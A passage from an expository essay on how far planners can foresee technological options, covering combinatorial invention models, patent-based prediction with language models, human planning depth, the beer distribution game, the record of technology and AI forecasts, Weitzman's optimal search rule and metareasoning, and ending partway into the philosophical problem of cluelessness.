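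No economy can make infinitely many inventions, so the model breaks down at the explosion. It assumes that all combinations of the same size are equally promising, that α never changes, and that there are always enough people, money and materials to try everything. Steel and colleagues note that world output over the past 2,000 years follows a similar curve, but they didn't fit the model to those figures, and other causes could produce the same shape.

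The explosion also depends on how long old inventions stay useful. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted a simple combinatorial model to American patents from 1980 on, which gave an infinite number of patents in 2027. They warned that choosing which years to fit was far from simple. In another version of their model, inventions drop out of use once enough newer ones have appeared, and growth is explosive at first but later becomes linear.

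These models count future items without identifying them. If the starting ingredients and the rules for combining them were known, a computer could in principle list the combinations, and the only difficulty would be how many there are. However, Kauffman and three physicists argue in *Biocosmology* (Cortês et al., 2022) that for living things, the space of possibilities itself grows unpredictably, so nobody could derive today's biosphere from physics even in principle. They describe their results as far from firmly established.

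The claim that the possibilities of technology cannot all be listed in advance is most plausible for uses. A list of every way to combine a telephone, a camera and a radio network would include the camera phone, but not people photographing a parking space to remember where they left the car, or a bank accepting a photograph of a cheque. A tree of consequences must include the uses as well as the devices. Perhaps an unlimited intelligence could deduce the uses from a complete description of the world, but no planner has such a description.

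### Are new combinations predictable?

New combinations are not random, which gives a forecaster some basis for prediction. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, studied what happens when people start to treat a combination as a single component, as the makers of GPS did with atomic clocks and satellites. They used English words made of letters, recipes made of ingredients, and therapies made of several drugs. For each combination, they calculated whether having it as a ready-made part would let a person make more words, recipes or therapies from a random handful of components.

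For recipes, only 9,839 of about 65 million combinations helped. Helpful combinations were not rare for drugs, at 1,381 of 3,130. In all three domains, at least 96% of the helpful combinations were already complete words, recipes or therapies. It may therefore help forecasters to look at finished products that could become parts of something else, although letters and recipes are very different from engineering. Fink and Teimouri also suggest why such forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. People will build next year's technologies partly from today's, and the following year's partly from next year's, so a forecaster who looks further ahead has to predict the ingredients too.

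Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on real inventions in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*. Patent offices label each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. The researchers used 1.3 million English-language patents from European records, and the 7,200 codes that appear on them, to try to predict which pairs of codes that had never appeared together on a patent would soon do so.

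The researchers trained a small language model on patent texts, with the codes added to its vocabulary as words. The model represents each use of a code as a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding text. Two codes count as similar if the closest 1% of their uses are close together. For the strictest test, the researchers used patents from 2019–2023 to rank pairs of codes that had never appeared together by similarity. They then checked the ranking against patents from 2024, which the model had not seen. They counted a pair as a true case only if its codes appeared together far more often than random labelling would produce, with the threshold set so that one pair in 20,000 passed.

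The model scored an AUC of 0.936. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with about 25 times as many parameters, which the researchers had also trained on patents, scored 0.856. In a separate test, similarities from 2006–2010 predicted first combinations about equally well in a series of later five-year windows, so the signal seems to last for years.

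Even with an AUC of 0.936, most of the leads are false because true pairs are so rare. One of the test sets had about 20 million pairs, of which roughly 1,000 were true. With this AUC, an average of 6.4% of the false pairs, or 1.28 million, rank above a true one. Suppose a company chose a cut-off that caught 80% of the true pairs and let through 10% of the false ones, which is about what this AUC allows. It would have a list of two million pairs, of which 800, or one in 2,500, were true. That is eight times better than picking at random, but the list is still far too long to investigate pair by pair. The top of the list may have a higher proportion of true pairs, but the AUC doesn't show how much higher.

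The method also covers only part of what a planner would want to list. It predicts pairs of existing classes, so it cannot anticipate a technology that needs a new class, and it misses inventions within a single class. Fenoaltea and colleagues acknowledge that many innovations combine three or more technologies. The 7,200 codes form about 26 million pairs but 62 billion triples. Even a correct prediction identifies only two fields that will be combined, not the invention, its users or its effects, such as those on water supplies. Rescher thought this kind of prediction possible, and the study is good evidence against any reading of Popper that makes the growth of knowledge wholly unpredictable.

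### Inevitable technologies and accidents of history

If different inventors would reach the same technologies sooner or later, a planner could list at least the main ones in advance. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In one famous case, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such cases suggest that once the ingredients exist and people want the result, somebody will put them together.

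But a list of simultaneous inventions includes only technologies that somebody invented. It can't show how many possible technologies were never found, or were found only centuries after their ingredients were available. One result from Fenoaltea and colleagues has the same weakness. Pairs of codes that first appeared together in 2023 had, on average, been unusually similar for almost 20 years, but the researchers chose those pairs because they had appeared together. Their forward-looking tests are better evidence.

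On the other side, economists have argued that small early events can decide which technology wins. A simple example is an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Balls are drawn at random, one at a time, and each is returned with another of the same colour. If the colours stand for two rival designs, each draw is a customer who copies an earlier one. The share of red balls always settles, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Someone who knows the rules perfectly can't predict at the start which design will lead, though after a thousand draws they can usually forecast the final share to within about three percentage points.

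Economists dispute how often real markets lock in a poor design this way. In 1985 Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard layout, which dates from the 1870s, had survived even though a better one was available. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the alternative layout was weak, and that its inventor had been involved in some of the tests. The question is even harder to settle for larger technologies. The pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear power reactor, grew out of a US Navy programme for submarines. Nobody can test whether starting with a civilian programme in the 1950s would have led to a safer or cheaper design.

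Much of this disagreement comes from describing technologies at different levels. Typewriters of some kind were probably bound to appear, but their keys could have been arranged differently. So a planner can list many broad functions with some confidence, but should expect to be wrong about designs. Unfortunately, safety, cost and side effects often depend on the design.

### Deciding with an incomplete list

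Decision theorists have tried to work out how a reasonable person should respond to discovering a possibility they had missed. The best-known proposal is Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person who learns that some possibilities are false removes them and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø reverse this. When a new possibility appears, the person scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so that their relative likelihoods stay the same. The person's attitudes to risk also stay the same.

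In the funding programme with an expected utility of 30, success was worth 100, a partial result 20 and failure 0. Suppose an adviser points out that the programme might contaminate groundwater, an outcome worth −100 that nobody had considered.

| Outcome | Before | If contamination gets 10% | If contamination gets 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Partial result | 50% | 45% | 30% |
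| Failure | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| Contamination | not considered | 10% | 40% |
| Expected utility | 30 | 17 | −22 |

Both updates follow the rule because they keep the old outcomes in the ratio 2 to 5 to 3. But the theory doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get, and the decision depends on it. If the new outcome gets more than about 23%, the programme is worse than doing nothing.

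Discovering a new outcome also increases the number of possible states of the world. Karni and Vierø define a state by what each available option would lead to. Ten programmes with three possible outcomes each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states. Adding a fourth outcome raises the number to 4¹⁰, or more than a million. In a later version of the theory, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states as well.

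Keeping the old ratios is not always reasonable, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem. Suppose officials think success is twice as likely as failure because a pilot plant ran well. An engineer then mentions that the pilot used unusually pure ore, and nobody had considered that purity might matter. Even before anyone tests ordinary ore, the officials should now think success is less than twice as likely as failure. For this reason, some philosophers, including Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, reject the rule as a general requirement.

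A planner could also prepare for surprises by including a "something else" branch from the start. Many philosophers distrust these branches because it is unclear what probability or value to give a possibility nobody can describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism against this worry and treats new awareness as a finer division of possibilities the person already had. If the officials had reserved 10% for "something else", they might now give 4% to contamination, keep 6% for whatever remains, and leave the other probabilities unchanged. This simplifies the update, but the officials still have to choose the initial 10%.

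Experience may help people judge when a list of possibilities is likely to be incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, start from the puzzle that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them, even though each new possibility takes them by surprise. A funder who had met serious unforeseen effects in three of the last 20 programmes could reasonably put the chance of such effects in the next one at about 15%, provided that it resembled the earlier ones, which a programme on a radically new technology might not. The funder would still need to judge how good or bad the unknown outcome might be, and past surprises have ranged from penicillin to the damage that refrigerants did to the ozone layer.

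## How far ahead do people look, and how accurate are they?

The limits described so far apply to any planner, however fast, but people stop well short of them. In laboratory tasks, people seem to plan between one and eight moves ahead, depending on the problem and how well they know it, and they ignore most of the branches within that range. It is harder to measure how far a ministry or a company looks ahead, but enough published technology forecasts have reached their target dates to show how accurate they were.

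### Measuring how far people plan

Nobody can directly observe how far ahead a person plans, and people's own accounts are only a rough guide, so psychologists usually infer it from people's choices. They write several computer models that plan in different ways, then check which one best predicts those choices.

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a task with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed sum of money. After learning the layout, the volunteers had to make two to eight moves from a random starting box and finish with as much money as possible. Eight moves allow 2⁸, or 256, sequences.

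At each step of the imagined sequence, the best-fitting model had some probability of stopping and counting everything beyond as zero, so its depth varied. If that probability were 20%, a gain four steps further on would get 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its proper weight, and one eight steps on would get 17%. The model also allowed a different stopping probability just after a large loss, and this was the higher of the two for 40 of the 46 volunteers. This tendency to stop thinking about a path after a large loss is called pruning. The model with pruning predicted 91% of choices, while a model that always searched the whole tree predicted 77%.

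Pruning is sensible if nothing good lies beyond the loss. To test whether people prune only then, the researchers set the large loss at 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the first group, an equally good route always avoided the loss, so pruning lost no money. In the other two, the best route sometimes ran through the loss to a gain of 140 pence. All three groups pruned about equally, and the second and third lost money by it. A simple dislike of losses doesn't explain the pruning, which remained after the researchers allowed for the volunteers weighing losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains.

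The length of the problem also mattered. When a loss was small enough to be worth taking, people would accept it at the start of a three-move problem, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. If officials think the same way, they may drop a research programme with an expensive first stage before considering what the later stages could bring. This is a guess, because the volunteers were playing for pence and, unlike officials, had no staff to write down the possible sequences of moves.

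### Practice, novelty and effort

A board game allows deeper planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a version of noughts and crosses played on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The paper's model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line, and then explores the most promising continuations. It also misses some patterns at random, as people do. The researchers fitted the model to each player's moves and measured that player's planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search tree.

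The estimates were between four and six moves, counting the opponent's replies, so a depth of six means three moves by each side. Thirty people played five sessions each, and their depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on Elo, the chess rating scale, which is enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

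The figure of four to six probably overstates what a person has clearly in mind. It exceeds both earlier estimates and what players report. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the model plans its later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower depths, though practice still increases them. In another experiment, people looked a little over half a move further ahead when the time limit was raised from 5 to 20 seconds a move, but they played no better because they also overlooked more patterns.

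People look less far ahead when a game is new to them. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues invented variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and winning rules, and had 302 people play some of them, playing each game once. They compared a model that looks one step ahead with a model that looks about five steps ahead and judges positions more expertly. The one-step model fitted people's moves best in 37 of 41 games. It did worse on ordinary noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and on some games where completing a line means losing. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves were left to consider, models that look further ahead fitted about as well.

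Even so, such shallow thinking gave useful answers. A separate group of 238 people estimated, from the rules alone, who would win each game and how often it would be drawn. Their estimates were consistent with each person imagining about six quick games. For the 78 games whose true value the researchers could calculate, the average estimates accounted for 62% of the variation in that value. The one-step model examines about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper one, so it is probably the better choice for someone deciding whether a game is worth playing.

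People can also look further when a problem requires it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares the first plans of participants, who had to collect gems, with those of computer planners that look one to eight steps ahead. At every level of difficulty, the planner that best matched most people was the shallowest one that could solve the problem. This suggests that the shallow search in new games was partly a choice to limit effort.

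To test more directly whether people use that effort well, psychologists made it visible. They hid the gains and losses on a map of possible routes and let people uncover them one click at a time, with a three-second wait after each click. The routes were only three moves long, so the experiment measured how people searched, not how far ahead they could look. On average, people earned 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They also adapted their method to the map. When the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes, many people started there and worked backwards.

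The participants had a complete map and knew how large the gains and losses could be, so they could judge where another click would be worthwhile. A planner choosing between technologies first has to work out what the options are and where they could lead. The laboratory results are good evidence that people search selectively and often do well with little effort, but only for problems where the map and the range of gains and losses are given.

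### Feedback and delay

In most of these tasks, each move had an immediate and fixed result, whereas technological choices usually take effect late and other people react to them. The best-known experiment with both delays and reactions is the Beer Distribution Game, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jay Forrester had argued there that human minds are poorly suited to such systems. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working paper behind a much-cited 1989 article, analysed how people played the game.

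Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, players receive orders from the customer below, fill what they can from stock, and order more from the supplier above. Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive at the first three stages. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The team tries to minimise its total cost, but the players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. Consumers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game.

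A single, permanent rise in demand caused large swings between shortage and surplus. Stocks ran out, and backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases. Then the delayed beer arrived, and stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases. The swings grew as orders passed up the supply chain, so a rise of only four cases a week in consumer demand led to factory orders that peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The average team's costs were ten times those of a computer benchmark.

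The benchmark is the lowest cost that Sterman could get from a simple ordering rule with the same information the players had. The best possible cost may be lower still, but it was too complicated to calculate. The sample was 11 games with 44 players, mostly MIT students and business executives. Sterman chose these games from 48 because their written records were accurate enough to use, and players who kept poor records may well have managed their stock worse.

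He then fitted the same kind of rule to each player's orders:

O = L + α(S′ − S − βK)

O is this week's order, L is the demand the player expects, S is the stock minus any backlog, and K is the amount ordered but not yet delivered. S′ is a target, and α is the share of the remaining gap that the player tries to close each week. The important number is β, the weight the player gives to beer already on its way, which should be 1. The players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a β above two-thirds.

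Suppose a retailer is 20 cases short, tries to close the whole gap every week, and has to wait four weeks for the first delivery. If the retailer takes full account of the cases already on order (β = 1), it orders 20 extra cases once. If it counts only 34% of them (β = 0.34), it orders 20, 13, 9 and 6 extra cases over the four weeks, so 48 cases arrive to fill a gap of 20. Sterman compares the error to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come. Most players blamed outside events for the waves, although consumer demand had changed only once and their own orders caused the rest of the variation.

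Companies can have good reasons to exaggerate their orders, for example if they expect rationing or don't know what customers will want. To rule these out as the cause of the swings in the game, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, kept consumer demand constant and told every player what it was. Orders still swung more and more widely up the chain, and players still gave too little weight to beer on its way. The researchers suggest that "coordination risk" is a further cause. A player who doubts that the others will order sensibly orders extra as protection, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

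A government that wants more electrical engineers faces a similar delay. It may expand university courses, see no new engineers for several years, expand the courses again, and end up with too many engineers. It has advantages that the players in the beer game lacked, such as being able to ask how many students have already enrolled. But asking helps only if officials take full account of the answer, and the players didn't take full account of their own earlier orders, even with the records in front of them.

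### The record of technology forecasts

The longest test of technology forecasts comes from a list that the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. It named 100 innovations they thought very likely to appear by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts to have come true in time. In computing and communications the figure was about 80%, which Albright linked to steady improvement in the underlying components.

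Kahn and Wiener's list includes only innovations they thought of, so scoring it can count their false alarms but not the innovations they missed. The panel also had to decide, with hindsight, whether loosely worded items had come true. In 2013, Fye and colleagues avoided some of these problems by collecting forecasts from many sources and methods, and by scoring separately whether an event had happened and how close it came to the predicted date. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. But the study could score only definite forecasts, which people may make mainly about technologies they understand well.

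*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports a more favourable result, rating the accuracy of forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 as "respectably high". The scoring took place before 2020, so it relied partly on judgements about where technologies were heading. The forecasts came mainly from published work. Armed forces also pay for much of the technology they forecast, which may help some forecasts come true.

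These studies don't show that military forecasters are better than Kahn and Wiener. The 2018 study warns that differences in method can make such assessments impossible to compare. A success rate also depends on how bold the forecasts were. Someone who predicts only that computers will get faster can be right nearly every time.

### A tournament with probabilities

It is easier to measure how bold a forecast is when it is given as a probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups expected much slower progress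 in artificial intelligence than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
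| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone would not prove much. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though weaker than four independent ones, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them.

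The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate progress in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while their respective predictions were $4.50 and $3.50. Superforecasters were closer on both climate questions, but experts were closer on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

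Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is a poor guide to the AI questions in the table, which are the kind a technology planner most needs to get right. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

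Participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so identifying the best short-term forecasters doesn't help a planner decide which of the long-term views is right.

### Technical and political forecasts

One detailed forecast of AI was much more accurate about technology than the tournament's participants were. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario, during a weekend workshop. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the scenario with events, using Kokotajlo's own review and an independent evaluation. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to come first, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then systems that carry out tasks. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close.

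Kokotajlo's political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. He expected a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological networks, and AI that changed many people's political views. He has since said that he was wrong about the propaganda and probably about the persuasion. The same thing happened with *AI 2027*, which he and several others published in 2025 after months of work. Nardo judges its technical forecasts roughly on track. But it predicted that China would combine its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were still competing separately in December.

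This is a small and favourable sample. People still discuss the 2021 scenario largely because so much of it came true, and many forgotten scenarios from that year did worse. The contrast between its technical and political parts is more informative than its overall success, because the same person wrote both at the same time. Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could extend measured trends in computing power and performance, but had no such trends for how voters or governments would respond. Kokotajlo's failed political predictions all had AI changing public life faster than it did, whereas the tournament's participants underestimated the technology itself.

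The beer game suggests why responses are so hard to foresee. Each player had to predict how three other people would react to one another, with delays, and did badly even when consumer demand was constant and known. A government choosing what to fund could use a long-running trend to estimate the price of batteries in ten years, with a wide margin for error. It should put much less trust in any prediction, including its own, of how suppliers, rivals and voters will have reacted by then.

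## When is it rational to stop searching?

A government that distrusts its forecasts can commission more of them, test more options or run its models for longer. All of this costs money and delays the decision, so at some point more search is probably not worth the expense and delay. Economists know exactly where that point is for one simple kind of problem, but philosophers disagree about whether more search would help at all with choices whose consequences may last for centuries.

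### A price for each unexplored option

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a searcher in front of several closed boxes. Each box contains a prize of unknown value, but the searcher knows the probability of each possible value. The searcher pays a fee to open each box, can open them in any order, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize found. The boxes could be rival ways of making the same product, where a company has to research each one before using it and will eventually use only one.

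In principle the searcher could work backwards through every possible sequence of openings, but ten boxes already allow 3.6 million orders. Weitzman proved that this is unnecessary. The searcher can give each box a reservation price z, which depends on that box alone, by solving

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the fee, x is the unknown prize, and E is the average over its possible values. The right-hand side is the average improvement the box would bring to someone who already held a prize worth z, counting a worse prize as no improvement. A searcher with a prize worth z would therefore be equally well off stopping or opening this one box. The rule is to open the boxes in descending order of z and stop when the best prize so far exceeds the z of every unopened box.

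Suppose option A pays 100 with probability 0.2 and option B pays 60 with probability 0.5. Each pays nothing otherwise and costs 5 to examine. Let z be the payoff already in hand at which the planner would be indifferent between stopping and examining the option. For A, 0.2 × (100 − z) = 5, so z = 75. For B, 0.5 × (60 − z) = 5, so z = 50. The planner should examine A first because its z is higher, even though B has the higher expected payoff after the cost of examination, 25 against 15.

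One time in five, the planner finds 100 and stops. Otherwise the planner pays another 5 to examine B. This plan is worth −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 60 − 5) = 35. A planner who starts with B will always go on to examine A, because even a find of 60 is below A's price of 75. That plan is worth 34. Both plans end with the same prize, but starting with A saves the 5 for examining B one time in five, which makes it worth 1 more on average.

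Adding a long shot, C, makes the pattern clearer:

| Option | Prize | Chance | Cost | Worth on its own | Reservation price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 20% | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 50% | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 5 | 500 |

The planner should now start with C, the option worth least on its own. Weitzman explains that the only reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance of a prize high enough to end the search. But a long shot's reservation price depends heavily on a small probability. If C's chance of success is 0.5% instead of 1%, its reservation price falls from 500 to zero, and few planners could tell those two chances apart for a new technology.

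Searching in the wrong order may not cost much, however. Weitzman's example has two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha costs less to develop, takes half the time and has a higher average payoff, but omega has a one-in-five chance of a very large saving, so a company should develop omega first. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

A reservation price does not depend on how bad the poor outcomes are, because the searcher can decline a bad prize. This is reasonable for a product that a company can choose not to sell, but not when the research itself is dangerous. Weitzman suggests in a footnote that the model can include a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and wipes out all rewards. If examining A carried a 10% risk of such an accident, its reservation price would drop from 75 to about 46, and the planner should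 start with B. The formula would still include only the lost prizes, so the planner would have to add any harm to other people to the cost of examining A.

### Why technologies don't fit the boxes

Weitzman warned that the rule depends on its assumptions more than one might suppose. It assumes that the searcher can eventually open every box. If the government can examine only one of A and B, it should choose B. The rule also assumes that the searcher has a complete list of boxes. A planner could treat looking for new options as another box with its own fee, but would then need to know the probability of finding something good and how good it would be.

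The rule also requires the boxes to be independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others. Technologies often share materials, components or scientific principles. Suppose A and B both use a new alloy, and A can work only if B does. B still has a 50% chance of working and A a 20% chance, so their reservation prices don't change. But a success with B now raises A's chance to 40%, and a failure rules A out. Starting with B is now worth 30.5 and starting with A is worth 29, but a planner who follows the original prices would still start with A.

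*Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) adapts the rule by updating the probabilities and recalculating the reservation prices after each box is opened. The searcher in this version is looking for a low price and tries to minimise the price paid plus the fees. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) reports that the adapted rule keeps this total within a constant multiple of what the best fixed order would achieve. But when the aim is to maximise the prize minus the fees, as it usually is in research, no efficient method can guarantee even a constant fraction of what the best fixed order would earn.

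Search is also harder to plan when some technologies can't be tested until others exist, as is often the case. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians et al., 2020) shows that a version of the reservation price still gives the best plan if each box has at most one prerequisite. If there are several routes to the same box, finding a plan that guarantees even a small fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard.

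Some of the other departures from the rule's assumptions matter less. Weitzman thought it would be very hard to model research that a company pays for in stages and can abandon. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a 2016 result that handles one version of this, in which the searcher gives each box a new price at each stage and always works on the one with the highest price. Governments also sometimes adopt a technology without testing it, which is like taking a box unopened. Finding the best plan is NP-hard when this is allowed, but planners who decide in advance which options they would test before taking can always get at least 80% of the best possible result. The rule is therefore a fair guide to a set of well-understood, separate projects, but a poor guide to a new field, where one experiment can change the prospects of everything else.

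### The value of more computation

Thinking about an option has a cost too, even if nobody runs an experiment. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, and used it to control a program that played the board game Othello. Its central quantity is the value of a computation:

value = E[worth of the best option after computing] − worth of the best option now − cost

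Suppose a ministry's best programme has an expected utility of 30 and a rival is estimated at 25. A detailed simulation is equally likely to revise the rival's figure to 10 or to 40. The ministry would keep its first choice if the figure were 10 and switch if it were 40, so its expected utility with the simulation is 35. The simulation is therefore worth running if doing so lowers utility by less than 5. If the simulation could only move the rival's figure to somewhere between 21 and 29, it would be worth nothing, however accurate it was, because the ministry would keep its first choice whatever the result. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter on the theory, lists these as the two reasons to skip a computation: it would use up more utility than it gains, or it can't make a difference.

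A planner who looks only one computation ahead will tend to stop too early. Suppose the present choice is worth 30 and a rival option is estimated at 20. A first test will move the estimate to 28 or 12, and if the result is 28, a second test will move it to 40 or 16, all at even odds. The first test alone can't change the decision, since 28 is still below 30, so this planner won't run it. But the two tests together have a one-in-four chance of revealing an option worth 10 more than the present choice, an average gain of 2.5. If each test reduces the payoff by 1, the average reduction is only 1.5, because the second test is run only half the time, so the search is worth starting.

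Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the average number of computations a rational planner runs can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the planner's score. The value of perfect information is how much higher the planner would score, on average, if it knew the true worth of every option before choosing. If that value is 12 and each simulation subtracts 0.5, the best plan runs at most 24 simulations on average.

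Sometimes the limit applies to every search, not only to the average. Consider a choice between an option with a known success rate and an untested one whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If each simulation reduces the planner's payoff by a hundredth of the value of a success, the planner should never run more than 22, whatever the results. If the reduction is ten times smaller, the limit rises to 247. Other cases have no limit. Suppose the known option succeeds half the time, and the untested one either a third or two-thirds of the time. If the reduction is small enough, the planner should continue for as long as successes and failures keep balancing out. A very long search is possible but extremely unlikely.

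Hay and colleagues also found that no system like Weitzman's prices works for these problems in general. In their example, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in each case, and examining either one takes 0.2 off the payoff. A planner with a fallback worth 0 should examine the first option first, while a planner with a fallback worth 1 should start with the second. Assigning each option a fixed price can't produce both orders. Unlike Weitzman's searcher, who has to open a box before taking it, someone who is only thinking about the options can choose one without examining it.

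### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Before officials choose a programme, they may have to choose how many simulations to run, and before that, how to choose that number. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes this as an endless series of decision problems. Each problem represents the officials' situation more completely than the one before, and there is no obvious place to stop.

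Some economists have tried to follow the series to infinity. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 how such a series can converge on a limit, and on this approach the rational choice is the one that is best at that limit. Thorstad doubts that anyone with limited time faces a problem of this kind. The political theorist Jon Elster proposed that people stop deliberating at some level and settle for what is good enough. Thorstad replies that this only postpones the difficulty, because people still have to decide what counts as good enough, in what order to look at the options, and when to change the standard.

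Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately. Officials might sensibly decide to spend a week on a small grant and then choose the wrong project, in which case the time they spent was reasonable but the choice was still bad. People can act on only the first few levels anyway, and at higher levels it may be rational to do nothing. Officials therefore don't have to solve all the levels at once, but they still have to work out for themselves how many simulations to run.

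In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed looking for the best program for an agent to run, rather than the best action or the best sequence of computations. A chess program that is certain to find the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that first works out which computations are worth doing might do no better, because working that out is often harder than the original problem. An agent is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better than its own on the same machine in the same kind of environment. Such a program must exist because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs (Russell, *Defining Intelligence*, 2017). The agent doesn't have to justify each decision about how long to think, because any rule for stopping is already part of the program.

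Someone still has to find the bounded-optimal program, so the hard thinking moves from the agent to its designer. This helps when the same program will make many decisions, as in Russell and Subramanian's example of an automated mail-sorting facility, where one program handles a long stream of letters. A research council that judges thousands of applications a year is in a similar position, and can compare different review procedures on past rounds. A country deciding once whether to build a nuclear industry has no such series of decisions. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that for a single decision in a single situation, finding the bounded-optimal program is the same as finding the best computations for that decision, which is the problem they wanted to avoid.

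### Consequences without a foreseeable end

The calculations so far gave each outcome a final value, but real consequences continue to spread long after anyone can trace them. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that this undermines consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out the steps of his argument. Many important acts affect who will exist, and a great many trivial acts help to cause such acts. Once different people exist, everything they and their descendants do is different too. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total, and Lenman concluded that they give a consequentialist little reason to prefer one act to another.

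The philosopher Hilary Greaves took up this argument in 2016. Her paper *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and so which child they have. The effects of replacing one child with another don't fade, because the child who is born will affect other conceptions in turn.

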